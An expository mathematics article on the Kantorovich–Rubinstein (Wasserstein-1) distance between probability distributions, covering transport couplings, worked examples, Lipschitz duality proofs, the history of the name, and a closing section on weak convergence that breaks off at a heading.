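# The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance and Lipschitz duality for comparing beliefs

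## What does it mean for two beliefs to be close?

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is one unit of sand heaped over the possible outcomes, the distance is the least total work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where the work of moving some sand is the amount moved times the distance it travels. The idea grew out of research on planning production and transport, and mathematicians now use it in probability, statistics, geometry and machine learning. Many of them call it the Wasserstein-1 distance, and computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance. Leonid Kantorovich and Gennadii Rubinstein proved that it equals the largest difference in expected value between the two distributions over all functions whose values at any two outcomes differ by at most the distance between those outcomes.

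### Beliefs and the spaces they live on

A belief is a probability measure on a space X of possible outcomes. It gives every event a probability between 0 and 1, the probabilities of non-overlapping events add up, and the whole space gets probability 1. For example, someone who thinks rain tomorrow has probability 0.7 holds a belief on a space with two points, rain and no rain. The expectation of a function under a belief is the average of its values weighted by probability. Under the rain belief, a ticket that pays 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has expectation 7. A belief that puts all its probability on one outcome x is called the point mass at x.

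A metric space is a set with a distance d(x,y) between any two of its points. The distance is zero exactly when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance through a third point. The number line with d(x,y) = |x − y| is the standard example. *Monge and Kantorovich problems* (Nenna, 2021) defines a metric space as compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints is compact. The whole line is not, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. The interval without its endpoint 0 is not compact either, because every subsequence of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which is not in the interval.

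Outcomes can be infinite sequences instead of numbers. A gambler who plays two slot machines forever produces an infinite sequence of actions and observations, such as left, win, left, lose, right, lose, and so on. This sequence is called a history. (*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses "histories" for finite sequences and "destinies" for infinite ones.) The gambler's policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on past actions and observations, for instance "stay with a machine until it loses, then switch". The environment is the rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation based on the past and the latest action, for instance "left pays with probability 0.3, right with probability 0.5". Together, the policy and environment determine a belief over histories. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a paper on repeated choice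 among such machines, sets up its problem this way.

Sometimes the evidence is not enough to determine a single belief. Suppose the gambler knows only that the left machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The beliefs in that range form a credal set, meaning a set of beliefs that contains every mixture of its members (it is convex) and every limit of its members (it is closed). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) attributes the term to Levi, and Walley later built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each machine but does not specify which member governs any given play. That member can depend on what happened in earlier plays, as though an adversary were choosing it. Hypotheses are also sets of beliefs in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa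 Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for research on AI alignment.

The word "closed" in that definition means that the set contains the limits of its members. To apply it, we have to know when a sequence of beliefs approaches a limit.

### Point masses that never get closer

The outcomes 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to 1, so we would naturally want the corresponding beliefs, the point masses at these outcomes, to converge to the point mass at 1.

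The sequence does not converge to the point mass at 1 under total variation (TV), which is the largest difference in probability that two beliefs give to any event, on a scale from 0 to 1. The event that the outcome is exactly 1 has probability 1 under the point mass at 1 and probability 0 under every member of the sequence. So every member is at the maximum distance, 1, from the supposed limit.

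Relative entropy does worse. It is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two beliefs assign, with the expectation taken under one of them. It is infinite whenever that belief gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out. This happens here for every member of the sequence, whichever belief is used for the expectation.

Total variation has the same problem with spread-out beliefs as with point masses. Let one belief be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and shift it to the right by s. The total variation between the original and shifted beliefs equals s until s reaches 1, where the intervals stop overlapping, and it stays at 1 after that. It is therefore the same for a shift of 2 as for a shift of 200. Thorpe's *Introduction to Optimal Transport* (2018) uses this example, with a closely related measure of overlap, to explain a failure in curve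 fitting. If the first guess does not overlap the target at all, a small shift leaves the discrepancy unchanged, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide the search. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between the two intervals is s, however large s becomes.

The definitions of total variation and relative entropy don't use the distance d between outcomes, so any one-to-one relabeling of the outcomes leaves both unchanged. This is appropriate for some purposes. Someone who bets everything on the outcome being exactly 1 loses the whole stake if it is 0.999, and total variation reflects that. But if the outcome is a temperature or a length, and its consequences vary gradually, then a belief in 0.999 is nearly as good as a belief in 1, and a measure of closeness should use d.

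### The cost of moving probability

A coupling of two beliefs μ and ν is a joint distribution π of two outcomes, x and y, such that x taken alone has distribution μ and y taken alone has distribution ν. In symbols, for all events A and B,

π(A × X) = μ(A) and π(X × B) = ν(B).

The beliefs μ and ν are the marginals of π. We can think of π as a transport plan, where π(x,y) is the amount of mass that moves from x to y. The condition on the marginals then means that the total mass sent from each x is μ(x) and the total mass received at each y is ν(y). Every pair of beliefs has at least one coupling, because we can always draw x from μ and y from ν independently. This transport plan is rather wasteful because it spreads the mass at each x over all the destinations in proportion to ν.

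The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, or KR distance, is the least expected distance between x and y over all couplings:

W(μ,ν) = min over π of ∫ d(x,y) dπ(x,y).

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance W has the same units as d, the distance between outcomes. If outcomes are lengths in metres, W is also in metres, whereas total variation is a unitless number between 0 and 1.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let μ put mass 0.6 at the point 0 and mass 0.4 at the point 3 on the number line, and let ν put all its mass at 1. Since everything has to end up at 1, there is only one coupling. Mass 0.6 travels from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, and mass 0.4 travels from 3 to 1, a distance of 2. The cost is

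0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4,

so W(μ,ν) = 1.4. The expected outcomes of the two beliefs are 1.2 and 1, which differ by only 0.2. The distance is much larger than that because mass has to move in both directions, and movement to the left does not cancel movement to the right.

When ν has two points, there is more than one way to move the mass of μ onto them. Suppose μ still puts mass 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 3, but ν now puts mass 0.5 at 1 and 0.5 at 4. If t is the mass that goes from 0 to 1, the marginals fix the rest: 0.6 − t goes from 0 to 4, 0.5 − t goes from 3 to 1, and t − 0.1 goes from 3 to 4. None of these amounts can be negative, so t lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The total cost is 3.3 − 4t. Independent drawing corresponds to t = 0.3 and has a cost of 2.1. The worst plan, at t = 0.1, has a cost of 2.9, and the best, at t = 0.5, has a cost of 1.3, which is the KR distance. With finitely many outcomes,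 the problem is always to minimise a linear cost under linear constraints, so it is a linear programme that standard software can solve.

Couplings allow mass to split. In the transport problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, every grain at a given place had to go to the same destination. Under that rule, μ can be moved onto ν in the 1.4 example, but ν cannot be moved onto μ, because the single heap at 1 would have to divide into 0.6 and 0.4. Kantorovich's version removes this asymmetry by using couplings.

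### Why a cheapest plan exists

The definition uses a minimum, whose existence has to be proved, because the average distance can approach a value that no plan attains. This happens under Monge's rule, as Nenna shows with an example in the plane. One unit of mass is spread evenly along a vertical segment. Half of it must end up on a parallel segment one unit to the left, and the other half on a parallel segment one unit to the right, so every grain must travel at least distance 1. Cutting the segment into thin strips, sending alternate strips left and right, and stretching each to fill the gaps brings the average distance as close to 1 as one likes. No map achieves exactly 1, because every grain would have to go straight across, and the mass would then arrive at twice the density the target allows. If mass may split, half of the mass at each point can go each way, and the average distance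 is exactly 1.

If the space X is compact, some coupling attains the minimum cost. To prove this, take a sequence of couplings π₁, π₂, … whose costs tend to the greatest lower bound of all the costs. Since X is compact, so is the space X × X of pairs, and every sequence of beliefs on a compact space has a weakly convergent subsequence. Some subsequence of the couplings therefore converges weakly to a belief π on X × X, which means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges to its expectation under π. It remains to check that π is a coupling of the same two beliefs and that its cost equals the greatest lower bound.

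The limit π is still a coupling of μ and ν. Any continuous function of x alone has the same expectation under each πₙ as under μ, so it also has that expectation under π. Expectations of continuous functions determine a belief, so the first marginal of π is μ. By the same argument, the second is ν.

The distance d(x,y) is continuous on X × X, and it is bounded because the space is compact. The expected distance under πₙ therefore converges to the expected distance under π, so π attains the lower bound.

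Compactness shortens the proof, but the result does not depend on it. Thorpe proves that a minimizing coupling exists on any complete metric space with a countable dense subset, such as the real line. Given any ε > 0, there are compact sets K and L such that μ leaves at most ε outside K and ν leaves at most ε outside L. Every coupling then leaves at most 2ε outside K × L, so Prokhorov's theorem gives the convergent subsequence. On an unbounded space the minimum can be infinite, so we consider only beliefs under which the expected distance from some fixed point is finite. On a compact space the minimum is always finite, because no mass travels further than the largest distance between two points.

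### Why it is a distance

W deserves the name of distance only if it satisfies the same conditions as d.

W is never negative, because d is never negative. It is symmetric, because reversing a plan from μ to ν gives a plan from ν to μ that moves mass the same average distance. W(μ,μ) = 0, because the plan that leaves all the mass in place moves it an average distance of zero.

The proof of the converse, that W(μ,ν) = 0 implies μ = ν, uses for the first time the fact that an optimal coupling exists. If the distance is zero, some coupling has expected distance zero, so under that coupling x and y are equal with probability 1. Any bounded continuous function then has the same expectation at x as at y, and therefore the same expectation under μ as under ν, so the two beliefs are the same.

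The triangle inequality takes a little more work, since it involves three beliefs while couplings involve two. Let ω be the third belief, let π be an optimal coupling of μ and ν, and let ρ be an optimal coupling of ν and ω. Both have ν as a marginal, and one can glue them together there. Draw y from ν; then draw x from its distribution under π given that y; then, independently, draw z from its distribution under ρ given the same y. With finitely many outcomes the resulting joint distribution is

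γ(x,y,z) = π(x,y) ρ(y,z) / ν(y)

wherever ν(y) is positive, and zero elsewhere. Sum over z, and ρ(y,z) adds up to ν(y), which cancels and leaves π(x,y). Sum over x instead, and ρ(y,z) remains. So the pair (x,y) has the joint distribution π, the pair (y,z) has the joint distribution ρ, and the pair (x,z) is a coupling of μ and ω. Its cost cannot be lower than the minimum, and d itself satisfies the triangle inequality, so

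W(μ,ω) ≤ E d(x,z) ≤ E d(x,y) + E d(y,z) = W(μ,ν) + W(ν,ω),

where E stands for expectation under γ. On general spaces Thorpe runs the same construction with conditional distributions and an integral over y in place of the fraction.

The glued plan need not be optimal. Let μ and ω both put mass 0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 1, and let ν be the point mass at 0.5. All the mass passes through 0.5 regardless of where it started, so the glued plan pairs x and z independently, at a cost of 0.5. The distance from μ to ω is 0, and the sum on the right-hand side is 1. The proof only needs the glued cost to lie between the distance and the sum.

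### Cases with a formula

The point masses at x and y have only one coupling, which moves all the mass a distance d(x,y). The distance between two point masses is therefore the distance between their points. For example, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … are at distances 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, … from the point mass at 1, so they converge to it, as they should. The space of beliefs thus contains a copy of the space of outcomes with all distances preserved. Vershik repeats the construction in *Kantorovich metric*. If X is compact, the space of beliefs on X with the KR distance is also a compact metric space, so one can form beliefs about beliefs, measure the distance between those, and continue indefinitely.

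If only one belief is a point mass, there is still a single coupling, and W is the expected distance from that point under the other belief. The 1.4 above is an example.

On the number line W equals the area between the two distribution functions. Write F(t) for the probability that μ gives to outcomes up to t, and G(t) for the same under ν. Then

W(μ,ν) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt.

De Angelis and Gray (2021) give an elementary proof in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*. The distance |x − y| is the length of the set of thresholds t that separate x from y, so the expected distance under a coupling is the integral, over all t, of the probability that exactly one of x and y lies at or below t. For a given t, that probability is F(t) + G(t) minus twice the probability that both lie at or below t. That joint probability cannot exceed the smaller of F(t) and G(t),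 so the integrand is at least |F(t) − G(t)| for every coupling. The coupling that matches the beliefs in order reaches this bound at every t. It pairs the lowest hundredth of μ with the lowest hundredth of ν, the next hundredth with the next, and so on.

The formula gives the same distance for the example. F is 0.6 from 0 up to 3 and 1 from 3 onward, while G is 0 below 1 and 1 from 1 onward. The gap is 0.6 between 0 and 1 and 0.4 between 1 and 3, so the area is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. For the two-point ν, matching in order gives the plan t = 0.5, which had the smallest average distance.

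De Angelis and Gray also point out two cases where the integral is unnecessary. If the ordered matching never moves mass to the left, W is the difference between the expected outcomes. If the two beliefs occupy ranges that do not overlap, every coupling moves mass that same average distance, so there is nothing to optimise. These formulas do not carry over to higher dimensions, where there is no order to match by. Vershik writes that there are apparently no explicit formulas in two or more dimensions.

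Total variation is the KR distance when any two distinct outcomes lie at distance 1. The expected distance between x and y under a coupling is then the probability that they differ. For any event A, the gap μ(A) − ν(A) is at most the probability that x falls in A and y does not, which is at most the probability that they differ, so no coupling has an expected distance below TV. With finitely many outcomes, a coupling achieves exactly TV if it leaves in place the mass that the two beliefs share at each point, which is the smaller of μ(x) and ν(x). This shared mass totals 1 − TV, and the rest moves a distance of 1. Thorpe proves the equality on general spaces. Total variation therefore treats all distinct outcomes as equally far apart, so 0.999 is no nearer to 1 than 0 is.

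The same plan bounds W in terms of TV on any space where distances never exceed some number D. It moves an amount of mass equal to TV, and none of that mass travels farther than D, so W ≤ D × TV. Two beliefs that are close in total variation are therefore also close in KR distance. The point masses approaching 1 show that the converse is false.

### Where the names come from

The distance is most often called the Wasserstein distance, after Leonid Vaserstein, who used it in a 1969 paper on Markov processes that describe large systems of automata. The term "Vasershtein distance" first appeared in a 1970 paper by Roland Dobrushin, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Wasserstein metric*, and "Wasserstein" became the usual English spelling. Corrado Gini had already defined the distance for discrete distributions on the line in 1914. It was also rediscovered after Vaserstein's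 paper. Donald Ornstein arrived at a version in ergodic theory in the early 1970s, and Vaserstein's web page includes a letter about another rediscovery, in John Hutchinson's 1981 paper on fractals. Cédric Villani calls the usual terminology "very questionable" in a bibliographical note that De Angelis and Gray reprint.

Kantorovich has the better claim. Vershik dates the first publication to a 1942 note, which contained the transport problem on a compact metric space, its dual problem, and a criterion for a plan to be optimal. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives 1940, but Vershik describes the paper it cites as being about linear extremal problems in general, so 1942 seems the safer date for this distance. Little followed for over a decade, largely for political reasons. Soviet ideologists had attacked Kantorovich's economic ideas, and Vershik (2007), in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*,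 recalls an unspoken ban on open discussion of this and related work that lasted until 1956.

Rubinstein, a pupil of Kantorovich, joined the work after the ban had lifted. The bibliography of *The Monge–Kantorovich problem* (2012) lists two joint papers by them, from 1957 and 1958. Vershik, who heard about the work from Rubinstein while it was under way, credits the 1958 paper with the step that gave the distance both their names, which was to turn the transport cost into a norm on differences of beliefs and identify the functions of bounded slope as the dual space of that norm.

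## Why do Lipschitz test functions give the same number as moving probability?

Kantorovich and Rubinstein's functions of bounded slope lead to a second way of computing the KR distance, one that does not involve transport. Take a test function f, meaning any real-valued function of the outcome, and compare its expectations under the two beliefs. We have to restrict f somehow, because doubling f doubles the gap. The restriction here is that f must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x,y) for all outcomes x and y. On the number line, the graph of such a function is never steeper than 1. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem says that

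W(μ,ν) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of E_μ f − E_ν f,

where E_μ f is the expectation of f under μ and "sup" stands for the least upper bound. The formula needs no absolute value, because −f is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. If two beliefs are at KR distance 0.1, their expectations of any 1-Lipschitz function differ by at most 0.1, and no smaller bound works for all such functions.

### Any plan bounds any test function

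Half of the theorem takes one line. For every coupling π and every 1-Lipschitz f,

E_μ f − E_ν f = ∫ (f(x) − f(y)) dπ(x,y) ≤ ∫ d(x,y) dπ(x,y).

The equality holds because π has marginals μ and ν, and the inequality holds because f is 1-Lipschitz. Both hold for every such f and π, so the largest gap in expectation is at most the least transport cost.

Every plan therefore gives an upper bound on W, and every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. If a plan and a function give the same number, both are optimal. In the first example above, μ puts 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 3, ν puts everything at 1, and the plan moves probability an average distance of 1.4. Let f(x) = |x − 1|. Then E_μ f = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 and E_ν f = 0, so the gap is also 1.4. The function f(x) = x gives a gap of only 0.2, the difference between the expected outcomes.

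On the number line there is a recipe for finding such functions. Let F and G again be the distribution functions of μ and ν. The slope of f at t contributes to the value of f at every outcome beyond t, and these outcomes have probability 1 − F(t) under μ and 1 − G(t) under ν. Hence

E_μ f − E_ν f = ∫ f′(t) (G(t) − F(t)) dt.

The slope f′(t) must lie between −1 and 1, so the best choice is 1 where G is larger and −1 where F is larger. The gap is then the area between F and G, which is W by the formula for the line. In the example, F is larger between 0 and 1 and G is larger between 1 and 3, so f should fall until 1 and rise afterwards, which gives |x − 1| up to an additive constant.

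With more dimensions, or with no order on the outcomes at all, this recipe is not available. The general proof starts with finite spaces.

### Finite spaces and the dual programme

For a finite X, the linear programme for the cheapest plan is:

minimise Σ d(x,y) π(x,y) over all π(x,y) ≥ 0,
subject to Σ_y π(x,y) = μ(x) for each x and Σ_x π(x,y) = ν(y) for each y.

Every linear programme has a dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the variables are φ(x) for each origin and ψ(y) for each destination, and we call them potentials. The dual is:

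maximise Σ φ(x) μ(x) + Σ ψ(y) ν(y),
subject to φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ d(x,y) for all x and y.

We can read the potentials as prices. Suppose a haulage firm charges φ(x) to load a unit of sand at x and ψ(y) to unload a unit at y, where some prices may be negative. The owner of the sand can also move it without the firm, at a cost of d(x,y) per unit. The constraint means that the firm never charges more than this on any route, so its revenue cannot exceed the owner's least cost. The dual problem is to maximize that revenue. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the maximum revenue equals the least cost, and some choice of prices achieves it.

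It remains to replace the two potentials with one 1-Lipschitz function. If we hold φ fixed, the highest unloading prices that the constraint allows are

φ^c(y) = min over x of d(x,y) − φ(x).

This function is the transform of φ. Write g for it.

First, g is 1-Lipschitz. For each fixed x, d(x,y) − φ(x) changes by at most d(y,y′) when y moves to y′, by the triangle inequality. A minimum of functions with this property also has it.

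Second, φ(x) ≤ −g(x) for every x. The minimum that defines g(x) includes the candidate d(x,x) − φ(x), which equals −φ(x), so g(x) ≤ −φ(x).

We can replace ψ with g and φ with −g without lowering any price, so the revenue doesn't fall. The new prices satisfy the constraint because g(y) − g(x) ≤ d(x,y). With f = −g, the revenue equals E_μ f − E_ν f. If the original prices were optimal, f is a 1-Lipschitz function whose gap is W(μ,ν), which proves the theorem for finite spaces.

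Léonard (2013) notes that applying the transform a second time only changes the sign of the first result. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives the same fact in the form g^c = −g for every 1-Lipschitz g.

Suppose φ is 0, −5 and 1 at the points 0, 1 and 3 from the example. The value −5 is lower than necessary, but it costs the firm nothing because μ has no mass at 1. The transform is 0, 1 and −1 at the three points. Negating these values gives f as 0, −1 and 1, which is |x − 1| − 1. The value at 1 has risen from −5 to −1, and the gap is 0.4 − (−1) = 1.4.

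We can also build f directly from an optimal plan, without the strong duality theorem. Suppose a traveller can go from any point to any other by paying the distance between them. If the plan moves mass from x to y, the traveller can also go from y to x and be paid d(x,y). Let h(z) be the least net cost of reaching z from a fixed starting point.

This least cost exists as long as no round trip has a negative total cost. Such a trip would go backwards from y₁ to x₁, forwards from x₁ to y₂, backwards from y₂ to x₂, and so on until it returned to y₁. (The triangle inequality lets us merge consecutive forward legs into one.) We could then take the same small amount of mass travelling from each xᵢ to yᵢ and send it to the next destination on the trip instead. Every origin would send and every destination would receive the same total as before, but the plan would cost less, which is impossible if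 it was already optimal.

Now let f = −h. The forward legs make h, and so f, 1-Lipschitz. The backward legs give h(x) ≤ h(y) − d(x,y) on every route the plan uses, so f(x) − f(y) ≥ d(x,y) there. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, the two sides are equal. Averaging this equality over the plan shows the gap for f equals the plan's cost.

### From finite sets to compact spaces

Let X be compact and let ε > 0. Then X has a finite subset N such that every point of X is within ε of some point of N. Otherwise, we could keep choosing points at least ε from all the earlier ones, and the resulting sequence would have no convergent subsequence.

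List the points of N, and send each x in X to the first point on the list that is within ε of it. Let μ_N and ν_N be the beliefs that result from moving μ and ν in this way. No mass has moved further than ε, so W(μ,μ_N) and W(ν,ν_N) are at most ε, and the triangle inequality gives

W(μ,ν) ≤ W(μ_N,ν_N) + 2ε.

The beliefs μ_N and ν_N live on a finite space, so some 1-Lipschitz function f on N has a gap of exactly W(μ_N,ν_N). To compare μ with ν, however, we need a function on all of X. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, showed how to extend f without making it steeper. For a finite set N his formula is

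F(x) = min over n in N of f(n) + d(n,x).

F is 1-Lipschitz because it is a minimum of 1-Lipschitz functions. At a point m of N, taking n = m gives f(m), and no other n gives a smaller value, since f is 1-Lipschitz on N and therefore f(n) + d(n,m) ≥ f(m). So F agrees with f on N.

Since F is 1-Lipschitz and no mass moved further than ε, replacing μ_N with μ changes the expectation of F by at most ε, and the same is true for ν. Therefore

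E_μ F − E_ν F ≥ W(μ_N,ν_N) − 2ε ≥ W(μ,ν) − 4ε.

We can make ε as small as we like, so the least upper bound of the gaps is at least W(μ,ν). Together with the easy half, this proves the theorem for compact spaces.

McShane's result applies to any subset of any metric space and to any bound K on the slope, with an infimum in place of the minimum when the subset is infinite. *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) also cites a footnote by Hassler Whitney, and the result is now named after both men. The formula above gives the largest extension. The smallest is the maximum over n of f(n) − d(n,x), and every other 1-Lipschitz extension lies between the two. In the example, suppose we know only that f(0) = 1 and f(3) = 2. At the point 1, the largest extension is 2 and the smallest is 0. All of ν's mass is at 1 and we want E_ν f to be low, so we choose the smallest extension, which is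 |x − 1| between 0 and 3.

### Proofs that avoid finite nets

Many textbooks prove the theorem with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends linear functionals from a subspace to the whole space while preserving an upper bound. For a compact X the argument is short. Consider the continuous functions on X × X that have the form φ(x) + ψ(y). Any coupling must give such a function the expectation

L(φ + ψ) = E_μ φ + E_ν ψ,

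so we know what a coupling does on this subspace before we have chosen one. For any continuous function u on X × X, let p(u) be the greatest lower bound of L(v) over all v in the subspace with v ≥ u. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends L to a linear functional Λ on all continuous functions such that Λ(u) ≤ p(u) for every u. It also lets us choose Λ(−d) = p(−d), so that Λ(d) is the supremum in the dual problem.

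If u ≤ 0, then p(u) ≤ 0 because v = 0 is one of the candidates, and so Λ(u) ≤ 0. By Riesz's representation theorem, Λ is therefore integration against a measure. This measure has marginals μ and ν because Λ agrees with L on the subspace, so it is a coupling, and its transport cost equals the dual supremum. The transform then reduces the two potentials to one function as before.

*Functional Analysis* (2021) uses the same kind of extension for the more general problem of whether prescribed joint distributions of several overlapping groups of variables are all marginals of a single distribution. The Hahn–Banach argument proves that a suitable coupling exists but doesn't show how to find it. The finite-net proof provides a procedure, because we can solve the linear programme on N with an error of at most 2ε.

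The minimax route starts from a penalty. Thickstun, in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality*, lets π be any non-negative measure, whatever its marginals, and adds φ(x) times the shortfall at each origin and ψ(y) times the shortfall at each destination to the cost. The total is

E_μ φ + E_ν ψ + ∫ (d(x,y) − φ(x) − ψ(y)) dπ(x,y).

If an opponent chooses φ and ψ after seeing π, they can make the total arbitrarily large whenever π has the wrong marginals, so our best choice is an optimal coupling, which gives a total of W(μ,ν). If the opponent chooses first and φ(x) + ψ(y) > d(x,y) for some pair, we can drive the total to minus infinity by putting more and more mass on that pair. The opponent must therefore respect the dual constraint, and our best reply is then π = 0, which leaves the dual objective. The hard part is to show that the order of the choices does not matter, and Thickstun relies on strong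 duality for this without proving it. He wrote the note to explain the Wasserstein GAN, a method for training a network that generates data. Its designers could not minimise over couplings directly, so they maximise over 1-Lipschitz functions.

### A best test function exists, and it determines the routes

On a compact space X, some 1-Lipschitz function attains the supremum. Let f₁, f₂, … be 1-Lipschitz functions whose gaps approach the supremum. Adding a constant to a function does not change its gap, because both beliefs have total mass 1, so we can assume that every fₙ is zero at the same point of X. Then |fₙ| is never larger than the greatest distance between two points of X. Since the functions share this bound and are all 1-Lipschitz, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives a subsequence that converges uniformly. Its limit f is also 1-Lipschitz. Uniform convergence makes the expectations converge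 under both beliefs, so the gap for f equals the supremum.

An optimal f gives us a test for optimal plans. For any coupling π,

cost of π = W(μ,ν) + ∫ (d(x,y) − f(x) + f(y)) dπ(x,y).

The integrand is never negative, so a plan is optimal exactly when it moves mass only between points where f(x) − f(y) = d(x,y), apart from a set of pairs with probability zero. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) calls this characterisation of optimal plans and functions the Kantorovich optimality criterion.

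The function f(x) = |x − 1| satisfies the condition. The plan moves probability from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 1, and f falls by 1 on the first route and by 2 on the second, which are the distances moved.

The formula also explains why the possible plans in the second example, where ν puts 0.5 at 1 and 0.5 at 4, cost 3.3 − 4t. An optimal function is f(x) = −x, whose gap is −1.2 − (−2.5) = 1.3. On every route to the right, f(x) − f(y) equals d, so mass moved along it adds nothing to the cost beyond this gap. On the leftward route from 3 to 1, d is 2 while f(x) − f(y) is −2, so each unit of mass adds 4. The plan sends 0.5 − t along this route, so its cost is 1.3 + 4(0.5 − t) = 3.3 − 4t.

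On the line, the condition means that f must fall with slope 1 in the direction of travel along every route. An optimal plan therefore never moves mass both right and left across the same stretch, because f cannot both rise and fall there.

There can still be several optimal plans. If we shift the uniform belief on the interval from 0 to 1 to the right by 0.5, the function f(x) = −x is optimal, so every plan that moves no mass to the left is optimal. For example, we can shift all the mass by 0.5, or leave the overlapping half in place and move the other half by 1. Both plans cost 0.5.

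### Only the difference between the beliefs matters

The gap E_μ f − E_ν f is the integral of f against μ − ν, which is a signed measure (one that may take negative values) with total mass zero. By the theorem, W(μ,ν) depends only on this difference. For example, if we mix both μ and ν half and half with any third belief ω, the contributions of ω cancel and the distance halves.

The transport definition makes it less obvious that mass shared by μ and ν does not affect the distance, because that mass might have allowed a plan with less total movement, measured as mass times distance. The triangle inequality rules this out. Suppose a plan moves some mass from x to z and the same amount from z to y. Leaving the mass at z in place and sending the mass at x straight to y would not increase the total movement. Some optimal plan therefore leaves all the shared mass in place and moves only the excess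 of μ over ν to where ν exceeds μ. The proof of the theorem in *On the Wasserstein distance and the Dobrushin uniqueness theorem* (2023) starts from the signed measure μ − ν.

We can also define the size of a signed measure η with total mass zero, under which the expected distance from a fixed point is finite, as

‖η‖ = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of |∫ f dη|,

so that W(μ,ν) = ‖μ − ν‖. As *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) explains, integration against η is a continuous linear functional on the space of Lipschitz functions that vanish at a chosen base point, and ‖η‖ is the norm of that functional.

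None of this carries over when the cost is squared distance. Let μ put 0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 1, and let ν put 0.5 at 1 and 0.5 at 2. If we leave the mass at 1 in place and move the rest from 0 to 2, the squared cost is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If we move everything one step to the right, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the shared mass is at 5 instead of 1, μ − ν is unchanged, but the least squared cost rises to 2 because the shared mass is no longer between 0 and 2. With the ordinary distance, the least cost is 1 in both cases.

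The squared distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality, since two steps of length 1 have squared lengths that add up to 2, while one step of length 2 has a squared length of 4. A dual problem with two potentials still exists, but we can no longer merge them into one. A single function f would have to satisfy f(x) − f(y) ≤ (x − y)² for all x and y. If we divide the interval between two points at distance s into n equal steps, f can change by at most (s/n)² across each step, and so by at most s²/n over the whole interval. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so f would have to be constant, and its gap would be zero for every pair of beliefs.

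### Beyond compact spaces

Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the theorem for compact spaces. Richard Dudley later extended it to separable metric spaces, those with a countable dense subset, and Alejandro de Acosta repaired a gap in Dudley's first proof. As before, the expected distance from some fixed point x₀ must be finite. Otherwise a 1-Lipschitz function can have an infinite expectation under both beliefs, which leaves the difference between the two expectations undefined.

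With that condition, a small change to the finite-net argument covers separable spaces. We divide X into countably many cells of diameter at most ε and choose a point in each. For each belief, we move the mass in the first n cells to the chosen points and the remaining mass to x₀. The first move adds at most ε to the total of mass times distance. The second adds the integral of d(x,x₀) over the remaining cells, which is below ε once n is large enough. The two resulting beliefs are supported on a finite set, and the rest of the proof is the same as before with 2ε in place of ε. This argument does not require X to be complete, but without completeness an optimal coupling may not exist, and W is then a greatest lower bound instead of a minimum.

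Duality also holds for metric spaces that are not separable. *A simple proof in Monge–Kantorovich duality theory* (2010) uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to extend a known duality theorem from complete separable metric spaces to arbitrary ones. The proof uses properties of Radon measures, for which the measure of a set can be approximated by the measures of compact sets inside it.

Rigo, in *A Note on Duality Theorems in Mass Transportation*, assumes only that one of the two beliefs gives probability 1 to some separable subset. His method resembles the finite-net proof, but he coarsens only one of the beliefs. He divides its space into countably many cells on which the cost hardly varies, solves the coarser problem, and spreads the mass within each cell to recover the original marginals. His theorem covers every cost that is continuous in each variable separately and lies between two sums, each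 of an integrable function of x and an integrable function of y. The distance d qualifies because it lies between 0 and d(x,x₀) + d(x₀,y).

Rigo's theorem covers any pair of beliefs in which at least one gives probability 1 to a separable set. He notes that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent with every belief on every metric space giving probability 1 to such a set, so hardly anything is left to prove for the KR distance.

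The open questions concern other costs. Rigo reports that duality holds for every measurable cost that lies between suitable integrable bounds, if at least one of the beliefs is perfect. Perfectness is a regularity condition that every belief on a complete separable space satisfies. Nobody knows whether duality can fail when neither belief is perfect. *A General Duality Theorem for the Monge–Kantorovich Transport Problem*, by Beiglböck, Leonard and Schachermayer, covers costs that may be infinite on some routes. It recovers duality on complete separable spaces by letting the plan leave a fraction ε of the mass unmoved and taking the limit of the least cost as ε tends to zero.

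## Why does this distance capture weak convergence on a compact space?

On a compact space, a sequence of beliefs μₙ converges weakly to μ exactly when W(μₙ,μ) tends to zero, so W is said to metrize weak convergence. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, two beliefs at a small distance W have nearly the same expectation for every 1-Lipschitz function. Weak convergence requires the expectations of all bounded continuous functions to converge, and many of these functions are not Lipschitz. One example is the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope is unbounded near 0. But weak convergence only requires convergence for each function separately, so some expectations can converge much more slowly than others. Since the two kinds of convergence agree on a compact space, a set of beliefs there, such as a credal set, contains its weak limits exactly when it contains its limits in W.

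### From a small distance to close expectations

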